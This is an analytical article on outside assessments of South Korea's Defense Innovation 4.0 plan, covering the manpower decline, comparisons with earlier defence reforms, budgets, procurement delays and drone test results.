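# Outside assessments and criticisms of South Korea's Defense Innovation 4.0

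## What the plan promised and who has assessed it

Defense Innovation 4.0 is a plan by South Korea's Ministry of National Defense to rebuild the country's armed forces around artificial intelligence (AI), drones and robots. The ministry began it in 2022, in the first months of President Yoon Suk-yeol's government. South Korea drafts nearly all able-bodied young men and keeps a large army facing nuclear-armed North Korea. But South Korea's birth rate is among the lowest in the world, so it has fewer young men to draft each year. The ministry proposed having machines do part of what soldiers do now.

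The plan took shape over about eight months. Defence minister Lee Jong-sup presented it to Yoon in late July 2022, according to Yang Uk's *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야* (2022), a magazine column arguing for mixed forces of crewed and unmanned units. By 10 August a ministry "promotion team" was holding its second meeting, Asia Economy reported in *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*. The ministry published a concept paper the same year. In December the Cabinet approved a decree for a presidential committee, chaired by Yoon, to draw up innovation plans, coordinate ministries and secure budgets, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to create presidential defense innovation committee* (2022). The basic plan, which turned the concept into tasks, came only on 3 March 2023, the date of The Korea Times' *S. Korea's military to introduce 'Kill Web' concept* (2023), so assessments made in 2022 address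 only the concept.

### Aims and fields of work

The Ministry of National Defense set out its reasoning in its concept paper, *국방혁신 4.0* ("Defense Innovation 4.0"). The plan's purpose is to build a military strong in AI and other advanced technology. Its objective is a set of core capabilities, by which the ministry means weapons, the infrastructure behind them and the skill to operate them. To get there, the ministry undertook to redesign every area of defence. It defined military innovation as technology, weapons, operating concepts and organisation working in harmony. This is a demanding standard, because buying thousands of drones without changing the military's units or way of fighting would not meet it. The ministry conceded in the same paper that the reforms it had pursued since 2006 had made the forces lighter but had done less to replace numbers with quality.

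The "4.0" refers to the fourth industrial revolution, a common label in South Korea for AI, big data, robotics and related technologies. It also marks the plan as the fourth major overhaul since the armed forces were founded. The first three were a long-term posture study in the 1980s, a five-year development plan in the 1990s and the defence reform of the 2000s. The number does not continue from Defense Reform 2.0, the previous government's plan, which was named as the sequel to Defense Reform 2020.

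The concept paper divided the work into five fields. A later English summary, the Ministry of National Defense's *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, has a different set of five.

| Field in the 2022 concept | What the ministry intended | Place in the later summary |
|---|---|---|
| Research and procurement | One research system for the military, industry, universities and institutes; a faster process for acquiring weapons; reorganised offices | Still a field, with a promise to shorten acquisition times significantly |
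| Technology base | AI and digital systems throughout defence; networks for unmanned systems; technical cooperation with the United States | No longer a field; AI infrastructure and a Defense AI Center (due in 2024) move under research and procurement |
| Force structure and management | New command and unit structures; a review of the size of the standing force; more technical specialists; better training and reserves | Still a field, now called military structure, education and training |
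| Strategy and operating concepts | A new military strategy; concepts for unmanned combat and for space, cyber and electromagnetic operations | Still a field |
| Advanced weapons | Unmanned and robotic combat systems in phases; more missile defence and strike weapons; a strategic command | Still a field, but without the missile forces and the strategic command |

The new field in the summary is countering North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the ministry put it first. The concept paper had already included its content under advanced weapons, as the "three-axis system": the Kill Chain for striking missiles before launch, a missile defence network, and a plan for massive retaliation. This part of the plan also includes the basic plan's most publicised idea, the Kill Web. The Kill Chain runs through its steps in a fixed order, whereas the Kill Web would let officers in the field revise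 target decisions along the way and would use cyber and electronic attacks to help stop a launch. The Korea Times reported that, according to an official, the Kill Web would make the Kill Chain more effective and would not replace it. The reordering makes the plan as a whole harder to judge, because a government could expand its missile forces, count that as progress on Defense Innovation 4.0, and still have done little about the shortage of soldiers.

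The central idea for addressing that shortage is manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed units and unmanned vehicles or aircraft fight together as one unit. The Ministry of National Defense assigned each service a trial in its 2022 policy programme, *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*. An army brigade was to pair crewed control vehicles with unmanned combat vehicles, and attack helicopters with drones. The navy would send an underwater robot to look for mines alongside a crewed minesweeper. The air force would fly fighters with a formation of stealthy drones, and the marines would land assault vehicles behind a robot that clears obstacles. After these trials, the ministry planned to extend teaming to more units as machine autonomy increased.

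Several of these pairings add a machine to an existing crew. This may make the crew safer or more effective, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed.

### The population argument

The ministry bases its case for urgency on figures in a footnote to the concept paper. South Korea had 290,000 men aged 20 in 2021, and the ministry expected 244,000 in 2030, 227,000 in 2035 and 135,000 in 2040. That is a fall of 53 per cent, nearly three fifths of it between 2035 and 2040. The ministry estimated that, under the conscription rules of 2022, the standing force would shrink to between 350,000 and 365,000 by 2040.

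Set against a force of 500,000, the level that earlier reforms had aimed for, that leaves a gap of 135,000 to 150,000 people, or 27 to 30 per cent. (The lower figure happens to equal the number of 20-year-old men in 2040, but one is a shortfall in the whole force and the other a single year's age group.)

The head count is the most certain part of the argument, because the men who will turn 20 in 2040 were born in 2020. Other official figures differ only a little. The Ministry of National Defense's English summary gave 257,000 men for 2022, 230,000 for 2035 and 130,000 for 2040. Song (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, a news feature on the shrinking pool of recruits, reports a newer ministry projection of 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043. All these figures count men of the right age, and Song cautions that medical examinations, alternative service and officer commissions reduce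 the number who can serve as conscripts.

The projected size of the force is less certain because it depends on policy. Rank-and-file soldiers serve 18 months, so the number in uniform at any time is about one and a half times a year's intake. Even if every man in the 2040 age group served, there would be only about 200,000 conscripts. Officers and non-commissioned officers would have to make up the other 150,000 or more. They number about 180,000 today, based on the 40 per cent share of some 450,000 active troops given in NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026), a report on the next government's reform. By this rough arithmetic, the country could reach the force size projected in 2022 only by keeping most of its career soldiers while the population they come from halves.

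The conscription rules may not last either. President Lee Jae Myung, Yoon's successor, has proposed cutting rank-and-file service from 18 months to 10 and recruiting more technically trained non-commissioned officers, according to *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026). Ten-month service would lower the maximum number of conscripts in 2040 from about 200,000 to about 112,000.

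The Ministry of National Defense said the plan would "resolve the problem of manpower shortage" by moving to a structure centred on manned-unmanned systems, with fewer personnel. But estimating the size of the future standing force was one of the basic plan's tasks. The 500,000 benchmark therefore comes from earlier reforms, and the ministry did not set the shortfall from that figure as a target for unmanned systems to fill. Under the ministry's wording, a deliberately smaller army would also count as a solution.

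The basic plan included trials of unmanned guarding at front-line outposts near the border, according to the Ministry of National Defense. Song reports that, under the successor reform, defence minister Ahn Gyu-back wants AI-assisted surveillance to cut the troops on that duty from about 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040. Meeting that target would free about 16,000 soldiers, some 11 or 12 per cent of the gap. The net reduction in troops would be smaller because, as Song points out, unmanned systems need operators, mechanics, data analysts and people to protect the networks.

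In August 2026 the ministry proposed cutting active troops by about 100,000 by 2040, which would leave roughly 350,000, the bottom of the range it had projected in 2022. The ministry still uses the figure of 500,000, but NewsTomato reports that this is now the target for all defence personnel, including civilians and part-time reservists.

### The assessors

Evaluators of South Korean defence plans have no agreed standard. *미래 국방환경에 부합한 국방개혁 발전방안* (2025), an article in the journal of the Korea Research Institute for Strategy on how to make the next reform succeed, argues that unclear indicators have long prevented objective evaluation, and that it is hard to tell whether successive governments achieved reform or only ordinary development. This criticism covers the whole series of reforms, of which Defense Innovation 4.0 is the latest before the one now in preparation.

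Four bodies could officially scrutinise the plan. The National Assembly's defence committee questions the minister and examines his bills and budget. Its members are independent of the ministry, but they are party politicians and hardly neutral about a president's flagship policy. The Assembly's budget office and research service are nonpartisan and work for the legislature. The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, is independent in its duties but constitutionally sits under the president, which makes it awkward for the board to audit a programme whose committee the president chaired.

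In October 2022 the ministry held a seminar on Defense Innovation 4.0 in the Assembly members' office building, the third in a series, and Lee Jong-sup gave the opening remarks. Jang, in *Responding to North Korea Threats and US-China Rivalry*, reported a call there for legal and institutional support. The seminar could be mistaken for an evaluation by the Assembly because of its venue, but the ministry was making the case for its own plan.

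The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) is closer to the ministry, which it serves as a research institute. *Reformist Cultural Inertia and Prospects for Defense Innovation 4.0 in South Korea*, published in KIDA's journal in 2023, evaluated the plan and found "bright prospects for success". It draws on a survey of 3,018 army officers who had completed the basic officer course. The article argues that high-tech forces need officers who can draw on the skills of everyone concerned, whatever their rank. It found that peers, instructors and the mass media already encouraged egalitarian attitudes, and that officers who complied with those norms, and those who adopted them as their own, tended to behave more inclusively.

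The survey of attitudes is useful evidence about the culture of the officer corps, which is one condition for the plan's success. It is weak support for a forecast about the whole plan because it cannot show whether the money will arrive or the robots will work. Publication in KIDA's journal also does not make the article KIDA's own assessment.

The Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a private think tank in Seoul, has looser ties to the ministry. In his October 2022 column, Yang Uk, a fellow there, discussed the plan by name and judged that it could survive a change of government, because the previous government had also foreseen the population cliff and begun planning for manned-unmanned forces. His condition was that the government should set goals it could reach within its term and prove the direction right by reaching them. Yang states that the column is not the institute's official opinion,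 and he wrote it five months before the basic plan appeared. Cha (2018), *『국방개혁 2.0』의 의미와 과제*, and Yang (2020), *『국방개혁 2.0』의 정예군*, are more critical, but both Asan papers concern the plan's predecessor, Defense Reform 2.0. Yang was teaching at Hannam University when he wrote the second.

Some of the most specific work on the plan comes from people in or close to the army, and it covers only parts of the plan. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Development of the Planning System*, looked at how the services plan their weapons needs; two of the four authors worked at the army's own research centre for future innovation. Park (2023), who was at an army academy, wrote about speeding up weapons research and development in *The Plans for Rapid Development of Advanced Weapons in Korea*. These writers know the system well, but they take the plan's goals as given and ask how to carry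 them out.

Foreign institutes have mostly addressed the plan indirectly. In *North Korea's Grey Huddle*, an issue brief from the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Sweden, Kim names Defense Innovation 4.0 and raises a doubt absent from the Korean evaluations that name the plan. Kim warns of drawbacks in fully automated weapons and notes that North Korea has spent decades refining an old-fashioned "analog" military against a technically superior enemy. The brief is about the contest between these two kinds of army, so it challenges the plan's premise but does not audit its progress. *The Future of U.S.-South Korea Defense Industry Cooperation on AI and Cybersecurity*, from the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI) in Washington, treats declining manpower as one of South Korea's structural constraints and proposes joint industrial work, starting with naval shipbuilding. The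 proposal is relevant to the plan's technology but does not evaluate it. KEI is also not an outsider, since it receives its funding from a South Korean state research institute.

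## Whether it differs from earlier reforms and can outlast a government

The idea of replacing soldiers with better weapons was 17 years old when the Ministry of National Defense began Defense Innovation 4.0. Yang noted in a 2020 paper for the Asan Institute that every reform promises to turn a mass army into a smaller, elite one with advanced weapons. The ministry made that promise again in 2022. The new plan could differ from the earlier attempts if the ministry had learned from them and the next government continued the work.

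### The same trade since 2005

Roh Moo-hyun's government drew up Defense Reform 2020 in 2005. South Korea had 690,000 troops in 2000, and Roh's planners wanted to reduce that to 500,000 by 2020, with fewer corps and divisions but more firepower in each. New equipment, including a tank, an infantry fighting vehicle and two types of helicopter, was meant to compensate for the smaller number of troops, according to Yang's October 2022 column.

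The model came largely from the United States, where the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld was pursuing "military transformation" in the early 2000s, the idea that surveillance and precision weapons would let a lighter force win quickly. Yang considered this the best model available at the time but pointed out that the two countries started from very different positions. The United States had no rival of its own size, and its air power could make up for a smaller army. South Korea faced about 1.1 million North Korean ground troops.

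Later governments kept the trade but changed the troop targets. In his 2018 paper, Cha lists a target of 517,000 troops in the 2009 revision and 522,000 in the 2012 and 2014 revisions. Moon Jae-in's government went back to 500,000 in Defense Reform 2.0, which it announced in July 2018.

| Plan | Troop target | Technology promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Reform 2020 (2005) | 500,000 by 2020 | New tanks, fighting vehicles and helicopters; better surveillance and precision weapons | Later governments raised the target and moved the date; the force still had about 600,000 people in 2017 |
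| Defense Reform 2.0 (2018) | 500,000 by 2022 | Army drones and robots; modern kit for each soldier; a light aircraft carrier | The force fell to about 477,000 by the end of 2023; the carrier lost its funding |
| Defense Innovation 4.0 (2022) | None; the ministry undertook to review the size of the force | AI-based manned-unmanned teaming; a command network linking all the services | Yoon lost office two years after the basic plan; drones were still scarce in ordinary units |
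| "Second defence reform" (2026) | About 350,000 active troops by 2040 | AI-based manned-unmanned teaming | In preparation |

The reduction in troops came late and then went too far. The figure of 477,000 comes from Yang's *대선 단골공약 모병제 도입 논란* (2025), a newspaper column on election pledges to recruit volunteers. The ministry had said it would hold the force at 500,000, with about 200,000 officers and non-commissioned officers and 300,000 conscripts. Yang puts the shortfall at about 22,000 people, or roughly six army brigades. The birth rate and the length of service determined the size of the force. Had the ministry controlled the trade of troops for machines, it would have kept 500,000 troops until the machines arrived. Yang expected the total to stay near 470,000 for another five or six years, but by August 2026 NewsTomato put it at about 450,000. The two counts may not cover exactly the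 same people, but the force appears to be shrinking faster than Yang forecast.

The improvement in weapons is harder to find. Yang compared the ministry's white papers of 2006 and 2018 and found about 300 more armoured vehicles, 700 more artillery pieces and 40 more launchers for surface-to-surface missiles. He found little that stood out among aircraft besides 40 F-35 stealth fighters. The army's 36 Apache attack helicopters arrived more than 15 years late and were half the number it had asked for. A count like this understates progress, since a new howitzer is more capable than the old one it replaces. Yang allows for that but still saw no fundamental change, and nothing on the scale of the planned cut in troops.

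The ministry largely agreed. In its 2022 concept paper, it called the earlier reforms' success on this point "limited". It blamed its own method, saying that it had moved gradually and tried to reform every area of defence at once, and so could not adopt new technology quickly. This diagnosis is fair, but although the ministry responded by adopting "selection and concentration" as a guiding strategy, it gave Defense Innovation 4.0 the same broad remit.

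The ministry had made this kind of admission before. Cha recorded that when it launched Defense Reform 2.0, it said repeated delays and setbacks had badly weakened the earlier reforms. He replied that the ministry needed to establish whether the cause was weak political will, poor public understanding or lack of money. The 2022 paper is an improvement by that standard because it at least names a cause.

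### The Asan criticisms applied to the new plan

Most of Cha's and Yang's complaints about Defense Reform 2.0 are specific enough to try on its successor.

Cha's main complaint was that no reform had explained how the forces would fight. The reforms had not made clear whether the aim in a war would be a full victory with a counter-offensive, the recovery of lost ground, a blow heavy enough to make the enemy stop, or just enough success to negotiate from, and each aim needs a different army. Cha also asked how the equipment the army was buying fitted together. He wanted to know how its "Warrior Platform", a set of modern weapons, protective gear and clothing for the individual soldier, related to the drones the army also wanted. He asked whether every soldier would wear it or only specialists, and whether they would be conscripts or volunteers. He accepted that some of the answers might be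 secret, but doubted that the ministry had them.

The ministry made strategy and operating concepts one of Defense Innovation 4.0's five fields of work, which concedes Cha's point but does not answer it. An answer has begun to appear at the lower level. On 14 October 2026 the army demonstrated how it expects small units to fight in 2040, with a drone, an unmanned vehicle and four-legged robots advancing through smoke ahead of the troops. The machines are meant to find threats and breach dangerous ground first, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). This is a recognisable tactic, and more than Cha had to assess in 2018. But the demonstration was staged for an audience and has no bearing on the purpose of a war.

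Both writers also thought the previous government had been vague about the enemy. Defense Reform 2.0 covered North Korea, "potential" threats and non-military dangers, and Cha could not tell which had priority. The new plan is clearly different, since the ministry came to give top priority to North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. Yang welcomed the change in 2022 as a return to normal. This priority may be the least durable part of the plan, because governments in Seoul differ more over North Korea than over drones. In his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October 2026, President Lee promised consistent practical steps to lower military tension, NewsTomato reported.

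The title of Yang's 2020 paper refers to missing "strategic direction" and "technical detail." By a lack of direction, he meant that the services were asking for the most capable weapons without saying what they were for. His examples were the light aircraft carrier and nuclear-powered submarines, which would cost trillions of won. Yoon's government put no money for the carrier in its 2023 budget proposal or the 2024 budget, and the military turned to a command ship for unmanned vessels and aircraft, according to Australian Defence Magazine. The command ship fits Defense Innovation 4.0 better and needs fewer supporting ships. But Edaily's *이재명 정부 국방개혁 본격화* (2026) lists building nuclear-powered submarines among the main items of Lee's reform.

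The criticism about technical detail is the most damaging, because Yang backed it with cases. In September 2020 the defence minister, Suh Wook, announced that the ministry had met about 72 per cent of its indicators across the reform's 42 tasks. Yang doubted that this had made the forces stronger. The armoured vehicles, frigates, tanker aircraft and F-35s then entering service were the work of earlier governments. The army had founded a drone and robot combat unit in 2018 and hoped to extend such units down to battalion level from 2021, but the first unit was only starting to work out its concept.

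He estimated that platoons and squads might have to wait ten years or more for usable drones. Korean industry could not yet build them to battlefield standard, and existing drones ran on mobile-phone frequencies, which would be unreliable in war. Units began receiving the army's new tactical communications network only in 2017, but it used WiBro, a Korean wireless standard that civilian networks had moved on from, so the military was already upgrading it to LTE, the 4G standard.

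Yang's remedy was to attach numbers to every claim and test them. His example was the powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps a soldier carry heavy loads. He reckoned that an American lead brigade must be able to fight for 96 hours without resupply, so the exoskeleton has to run that long, but batteries did not last 96 hours. He considered talk of "lethality" or "survivability" without such figures wordplay. The figures should come from combat or from repeated combat experiments, but the services did not have enough money of their own to run the experiments.

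The ministry addressed this last point, at least in its concept paper, which called for using data from specialised combat experiments to carry out the plan's short-term tasks, those due within five years. The paper did not say what the experiments would cost or who would pay for them.

Little had changed on drones by the end of Yoon's presidency. In May 2025 Yang wrote that even battalions could not use them freely, let alone platoons. Some firms were passing off Chinese drones as Korean, and requirements for secure communications had pushed up prices. He thought North Korea was now ahead in drone warfare, having learned it against Ukraine while suffering some 4,000 casualties.

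The schedule has since become more concrete. Song reports that the army is to receive 11,265 commercial drones for training in 2026, about one for every 40 active troops across all the services. The ministry plans to start fielding short-range reconnaissance drones and small attack drones in earnest from 2028 and to have more than 20,000 cheap, expendable ones by 2030. If the ministry keeps to these dates, Yang's estimate will prove about right or slightly pessimistic. The ministry also makes the kind of claim Yang objected to, saying it will expand its drone force about 30-fold by 2040 without publishing the present number or the target.

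Finally, Cha criticised the ministry for basing Defense Reform 2.0 on defence spending growing by 7.5 per cent a year. The 2005 plan had assumed about 9 per cent, and Cha showed that growth had never reached that rate, peaking at 8.8 per cent and dropping to about 2 per cent in 2010. The 2022 concept paper was more cautious and listed slower growth in defence spending among the expected difficulties.

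### The case that it would last

Two years after his critical paper, Yang was much more hopeful about Defense Innovation 4.0. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so a defence plan needs the support of later governments to last. Yang thought this plan could win that support if Yoon's government met its goals before leaving office, because work on manned-unmanned forces had begun under Moon and both political camps therefore shared the central idea. He also returned to a weakness he had described in 2020, warning that AI and unmanned systems would be useless without a reliable high-capacity network.

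That condition was not met, because the National Assembly impeached Yoon in December 2024, after he declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. His government had the basic plan for only 21 months before the impeachment. Even the short-term tasks were planned over five years, and Yang's own account of the battalions shows how little of the reform had reached ordinary units.

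His forecast held anyway. The plan's aim survived a change of party and its sponsor's disgrace, seemingly for the first reason Yang gave, that any government would face the same shortage of young men. The war in Ukraine strengthened that reason by showing what cheap drones could do. A failed plan would therefore probably have had the same successor, so the survival of manned-unmanned teaming as a policy is poor evidence that Defense Innovation 4.0 worked.

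### What became of it under Lee

Yang was still using the name Defense Innovation 4.0 for the ministry's policy in May 2025, a few weeks after Yoon's presidency ended. On 5 August 2026, Lee's government presented its own programme as a second defence reform, returning to the word "reform", which governments had used before Yoon. It is unclear whether anyone formally ended Defense Innovation 4.0.

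The fate of the presidential committee is equally unclear. Other bodies now do some of the same coordinating work. One is the National AI Strategy Committee, which Lee's government launched in September 2025. Its national plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), makes defence one of 12 strategic fields and assigns the defence ministry 23 of 326 policy recommendations. The committee wants a chief AI officer for defence and a faster way to bring AI into the forces. Unlike Yoon's committee, which was a defence body centred on AI, it must divide its attention between defence and other areas such as health, industry and culture.

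The tasks have mostly continued, often under new management. In June 2026 the ministry reorganised the command of drone operations, set up a joint drone headquarters and announced drone training for all 500,000 service members (Bahk 2026, *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*). In October it opened an AI research centre south of Seoul with Ajou University, where humanoid and many-legged robots will train to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect hazardous chemicals. It is the first of five regional centres (Jhoo 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). The earlier plan had provided for a single Defense AI Center by 2024. The work also continued through another change of leadership. By 20 September the president had nominated a new defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, a former deputy commander of the joint command with the United States, Segye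 Ilbo reported.

Budget lines are the hardest part to trace. Funding for the aircraft carrier clearly stopped, with no money two years in a row, but the drone effort has had no such break. Song reports that the ministry has 33 billion won in 2026 for its "500,000 drone warriors" training scheme, but that label is new, and it is unclear how many tasks from the 2023 basic plan kept their own funding.

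Lee's government has changed the old plan most on personnel. In 2022 the ministry left the size of the force open, but it has now committed to a number and a composition. Oh (2026), in *64년 만의 병 계급 대수술*, reports that the ministry will keep conscription, add a voluntary track and reduce the conscript ranks from four to three. Lee said in his October speech that young men will choose between a short term as a private and longer service as a technically trained non-commissioned officer. Career personnel are to make up 63 per cent of active troops by 2040, up from 40 per cent. NewsTomato reports that the ministry wants to raise starting pay for the lowest non-commissioned rank to 40 million won a year by 2029.

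The proportions would be hard to meet. In a force of 350,000, 63 per cent is about 220,000 career soldiers, some 40,000 more than today, recruited from an age group half the size of today's. The remaining 37 per cent is about 130,000 conscripts, but ten-month service could supply only roughly 112,000 even if nobody chose the longer track. Yang had warned of a shortage in 2025, when the idea was still a campaign pledge. He calculated that if most men chose ten months, the forces would lose 120,000 people and fall below 300,000 in the 2040s.

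## Whether the money, procurement and technology can deliver it

If the forces shrink towards 300,000 in the 2040s, the machines meant to make up for the lost troops have to be in service by then. South Korea takes 14 years on average to acquire a new weapon, according to *격동의 2025년 안보, 한국군이 준비할 새로운 미래* (Yang, 2025), a column on security threats that does not mention Defense Innovation 4.0. At that pace, a weapon requested in 2026 would arrive in 2040. Yoon's government promised to cut the average to seven years, which would bring the date forward to 2033. Yang thought that even in half the time, acquiring a weapon would still be slow and expensive.

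The average covers all weapons, and a small drone should take much less time than a fighter. But progress on one of the simpler projects, a coastal surveillance drone, has not been encouraging. The military was already pressing companies for one under a fast-track scheme that began in 2020, and a candidate for the same role failed its tests in 2026.

### The budget

Defence spending grew by 4.4 per cent in 2023, 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 3.1 per cent in 2025, the three budgets of Yoon's presidency, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*. No total cost for Defense Innovation 4.0 was found, so the closest comparison is the 7.5 per cent annual growth that the ministry had assumed for Defense Reform 2.0. At that rate, the 2025 budget would have been about 67.8 trillion won. It was 61.2 trillion, in line with the ministry's 2022 warning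 about slower growth.

Growth in the defence budget reached 7.5 per cent only in 2026, under Lee. Force improvement, which covers new weapons and their development, received 20 trillion won that year, or 30.3 per cent of the budget, while 35.9 per cent went to personnel. A smaller force will not necessarily move spending from personnel to weapons, because Lee's government wants more career soldiers and is paying them more.

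Spending on AI-based manned-unmanned teaming, the plan's central idea, rose late. The ministry's 2026 proposal included 340.2 billion won for it, up 78 per cent, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025). That implies only about 190 billion won in 2025, Yoon's last budget. For 2027 the ministry requested 772.7 billion won for a wider category covering both AI-based and manned-unmanned systems, 55.5 per cent more than in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026).

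The total depends on what it includes. Choi (2026), in *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영*, reports that the same 2027 proposal includes 1.2 trillion won for manned-unmanned systems using AI, robots and drones, up from 800 billion. Even the larger figure is small compared with the 3.3 trillion won proposed for producing one type of aircraft, the KF-21 fighter.

### What the National Assembly changed

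There is no known review of these AI and unmanned programmes by the National Assembly's budget office. The Assembly's view can only be inferred from its changes to the budget, which are a poor substitute for a review because lawmakers cut programmes for many reasons.

In December 2024 the Assembly cut 340.9 billion won from the proposed 2025 defence budget, including money for drone countermeasures, Bizhankook reported. Lawmakers voted a week after Yoon had declared martial law, when a technical assessment was unlikely. One cut took 570 million won, less than 1 per cent, from the 71.2 billion proposed for an anti-drone laser.

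On 16 November 2026 the Assembly's defence committee voted for a net increase of 1.4 trillion won over the government's proposal for the 2027 budget. According to Park Su-chan (2026), in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나*, funding rose for the KF-21 and Apache attack helicopters but fell for border outposts and loitering drones, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. The ministry's clearest goal for replacing soldiers with machines is at those outposts.

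The full Assembly did not adopt the committee's increase. On 2 December it passed a budget of 72.7 trillion won, about 620 billion won less than the government had proposed, according to Lee Jong-yoon (2026), in *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정*. More than half of the gross cuts came from assuming a stronger won, which makes imported weapons cheaper. AI and manned-unmanned systems received 721.3 billion won, 45 per cent more than in 2026 but 6.7 per cent less than the ministry had requested, while force improvement as a whole was cut by only 1.9 per cent. Cheaper imports may explain part of the difference.

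The final budget also includes 28.5 billion won for a new programme of AI trials in transport, base security and the handling of dangerous materials. The government chose these jobs because they could need far fewer troops if machines helped do them. The programme is closer to the plan's original purpose than most of the plan's spending, but it accounts for about 4 per cent of the AI and manned-unmanned total.

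### From a stated need to a contract

A weapons program begins when a military service states what it needs. In their 2023 article on planning for Defense Innovation 4.0, Lee and colleagues found weaknesses at this step. The army, navy and air force are supposed to study a concept and test it in combat experiments before making a request, but they make little use of experiments, and the studies have no clear place in the budget.

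The services then lose control over which core technologies are funded, because the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the state's weapons laboratory and a technology-planning institute decide. Officers can comment and sit on committees, but a service's proposal must compete with ideas from companies and universities. Lee and colleagues wanted each service to choose some projects and eventually run its own laboratory, as the US Army does.

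The army, where two of the four worked, would gain from this change. But giving the services more choice would help only if they had enough people able to write a good requirement. They have often failed to state clearly what they want from AI, so more money has gone to maturing technologies than to building finished systems. In early 2023 the army had about 50 AI specialists at its headquarters and training command.

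More research money alone would not solve the problem, because researchers have been slow to spend what they have. Kim, Park and Jang (2025), in *An Analysis of Budget Execution Status and Characteristics by Project Type*, examined 224 defence research projects between December 2021 and April 2025. The projects had spent 325 billion of their 590 billion won, or 55 per cent. Core-technology projects, which prepare the technology for a specific weapon, spent an average of only 27.5 per cent of their money in the first year, and half spent less than 17 per cent.

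The study covers defence research in general and leaves out the established arms manufacturers, whose accounts are in a different system. Unspent money is not necessarily a sign of failure, because many projects were still running. But the share spent rose to about 70 per cent in the second year, which suggests that projects have trouble getting started. Universities spent 65.5 per cent of their core-technology money, compared with 48.6 per cent for companies.

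In 2020 DAPA created a faster route, the rapid acquisition scheme, in which a company sells the military a small number of products for trial and must deliver them within six months of signing. By the end of 2022 DAPA had selected 30 projects, and 16 of them had missed their delivery dates, according to Asia Economy's *Rapid Weapon Acquisition Must Not Remain Just Words*. People in the industry blamed DAPA for choosing projects without checking whether companies could deliver. In the leading example, the coastal drone, the military wanted delivery of an aircraft that nobody had yet developed.

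The scheme also did not promise a further order to companies that delivered on time, so a company could meet every condition and still lose its development costs. Lee and colleagues judged it extremely difficult to get from a rapid purchase to regular service within two or three years. This is the most useful criticism of the scheme, since faster trials do little for the troops if the product must then wait for ordinary procurement.

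Yoon's innovation committee responded by asking for more speed. At its third meeting, the military pledged the cut from 14 years to seven. In May 2024 the committee said it would make more use of rapid acquisition and more than double the number of drones by 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Jang Hojin, Director of National Security Office, "Double the Number of Drones by 2026"*. It also planned to raise spending on upgrades from about 1 per cent of force improvement money to about 5 per cent, which in the 2026 budget would be a rise from 200 billion won to 1 trillion.

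The upgrade target deserves more attention than the drone target. Computers and software age much faster than the vehicles that carry them, so an AI system would need updating far more often than a gun. Asia Economy reports that lawmakers complained in 2011 about the K-9 howitzer's computer, a type dating from the 1980s.

### What KIDA's researcher proposed

At the ministry's October 2022 seminar, Park Joon-soo, who headed acquisition research at KIDA, proposed ways to redesign the whole process. Jang reported that Park wanted a defence science and technology strategy committee directly under the minister, so that force planners and technology planners would work from the same strategy. Park also suggested a "defense innovation platform" and joint development of the systems the military uses for experiments. Ha Tae-jung of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a state research body,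 called for a dedicated rapid acquisition agency and many more competitive research projects.

The Ministry of National Defense adopted the general aims. In its English summary of the plan, it promised a shorter requirements and analysis phase, research projects led by each service, a reorganised rapid acquisition programme and a stronger policy role for itself. The service-led projects partly provide what Lee and colleagues wanted. But there is no sign that the ministry created Park's committee or Ha's agency, and it is unclear what became of the platform and the joint experiment systems.

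Other bodies have taken on parts of the committee's job. In June 2024 the ministry established the legal basis for a data and AI committee, chaired by the vice-minister, that helps decide which AI projects the forces need. Under Lee, the ministry created the post of assistant minister for AI and advanced technology. A draft decree from early 2026 would give that official the seat now held by the director-general for force policy on the committee that oversees weapons programmes. This serves Park's purpose in a different way, more than three years later.

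### The unmanned vehicle and its rivals

Home-built unmanned systems can receive far less money than requested, even after the military selects them. In July 2026 the military chose Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, a small robot that carries loads and supports infantry, as its multipurpose unmanned vehicle. DAPA then requested 8.8 billion won for the project, but the government included 350 million in its 2027 budget proposal. Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026) reported this as 3 per cent of the request, though it is about 4 per cent. The figures came from a DAPA document given to Yoo Yong-won, an opposition member of the defence committee.

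| Programme | DAPA's request (billion won) | Government's proposal (billion won) | Share | Test result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle | 8.8 | 0.35 | 4% | The military judged it fit for combat |
| Coastal reconnaissance drone | 43.4 | 0.24 | 0.6% | Evaluators stopped the test when it fell short |
| Rifle-firing drone | 10.3 | 4.299 | 42% | Both competing models failed |
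| Medium-range loitering munition, to be bought abroad | 40.329 | 38.353 | 95% | None reported |

The three programmes with South Korean bidders would receive less than 8 per cent of the funding DAPA had requested for them. Yoo called the government's response slow, and critics in the article accused the military of neglecting domestic industry.

The stated reason for the cuts was that the systems had not met performance requirements and their projects were late. This is a good reason to hold back money for the two drones. Financial News' *Domestic Unmanned Systems Draw Strong Interest Despite Being Undervalued* (2026) gives the test results and adds that a medium-sized loitering drone under development in South Korea crashed four seconds after take-off during a sea trial in August. Buying such weapons abroad is defensible if the military wants them soon.

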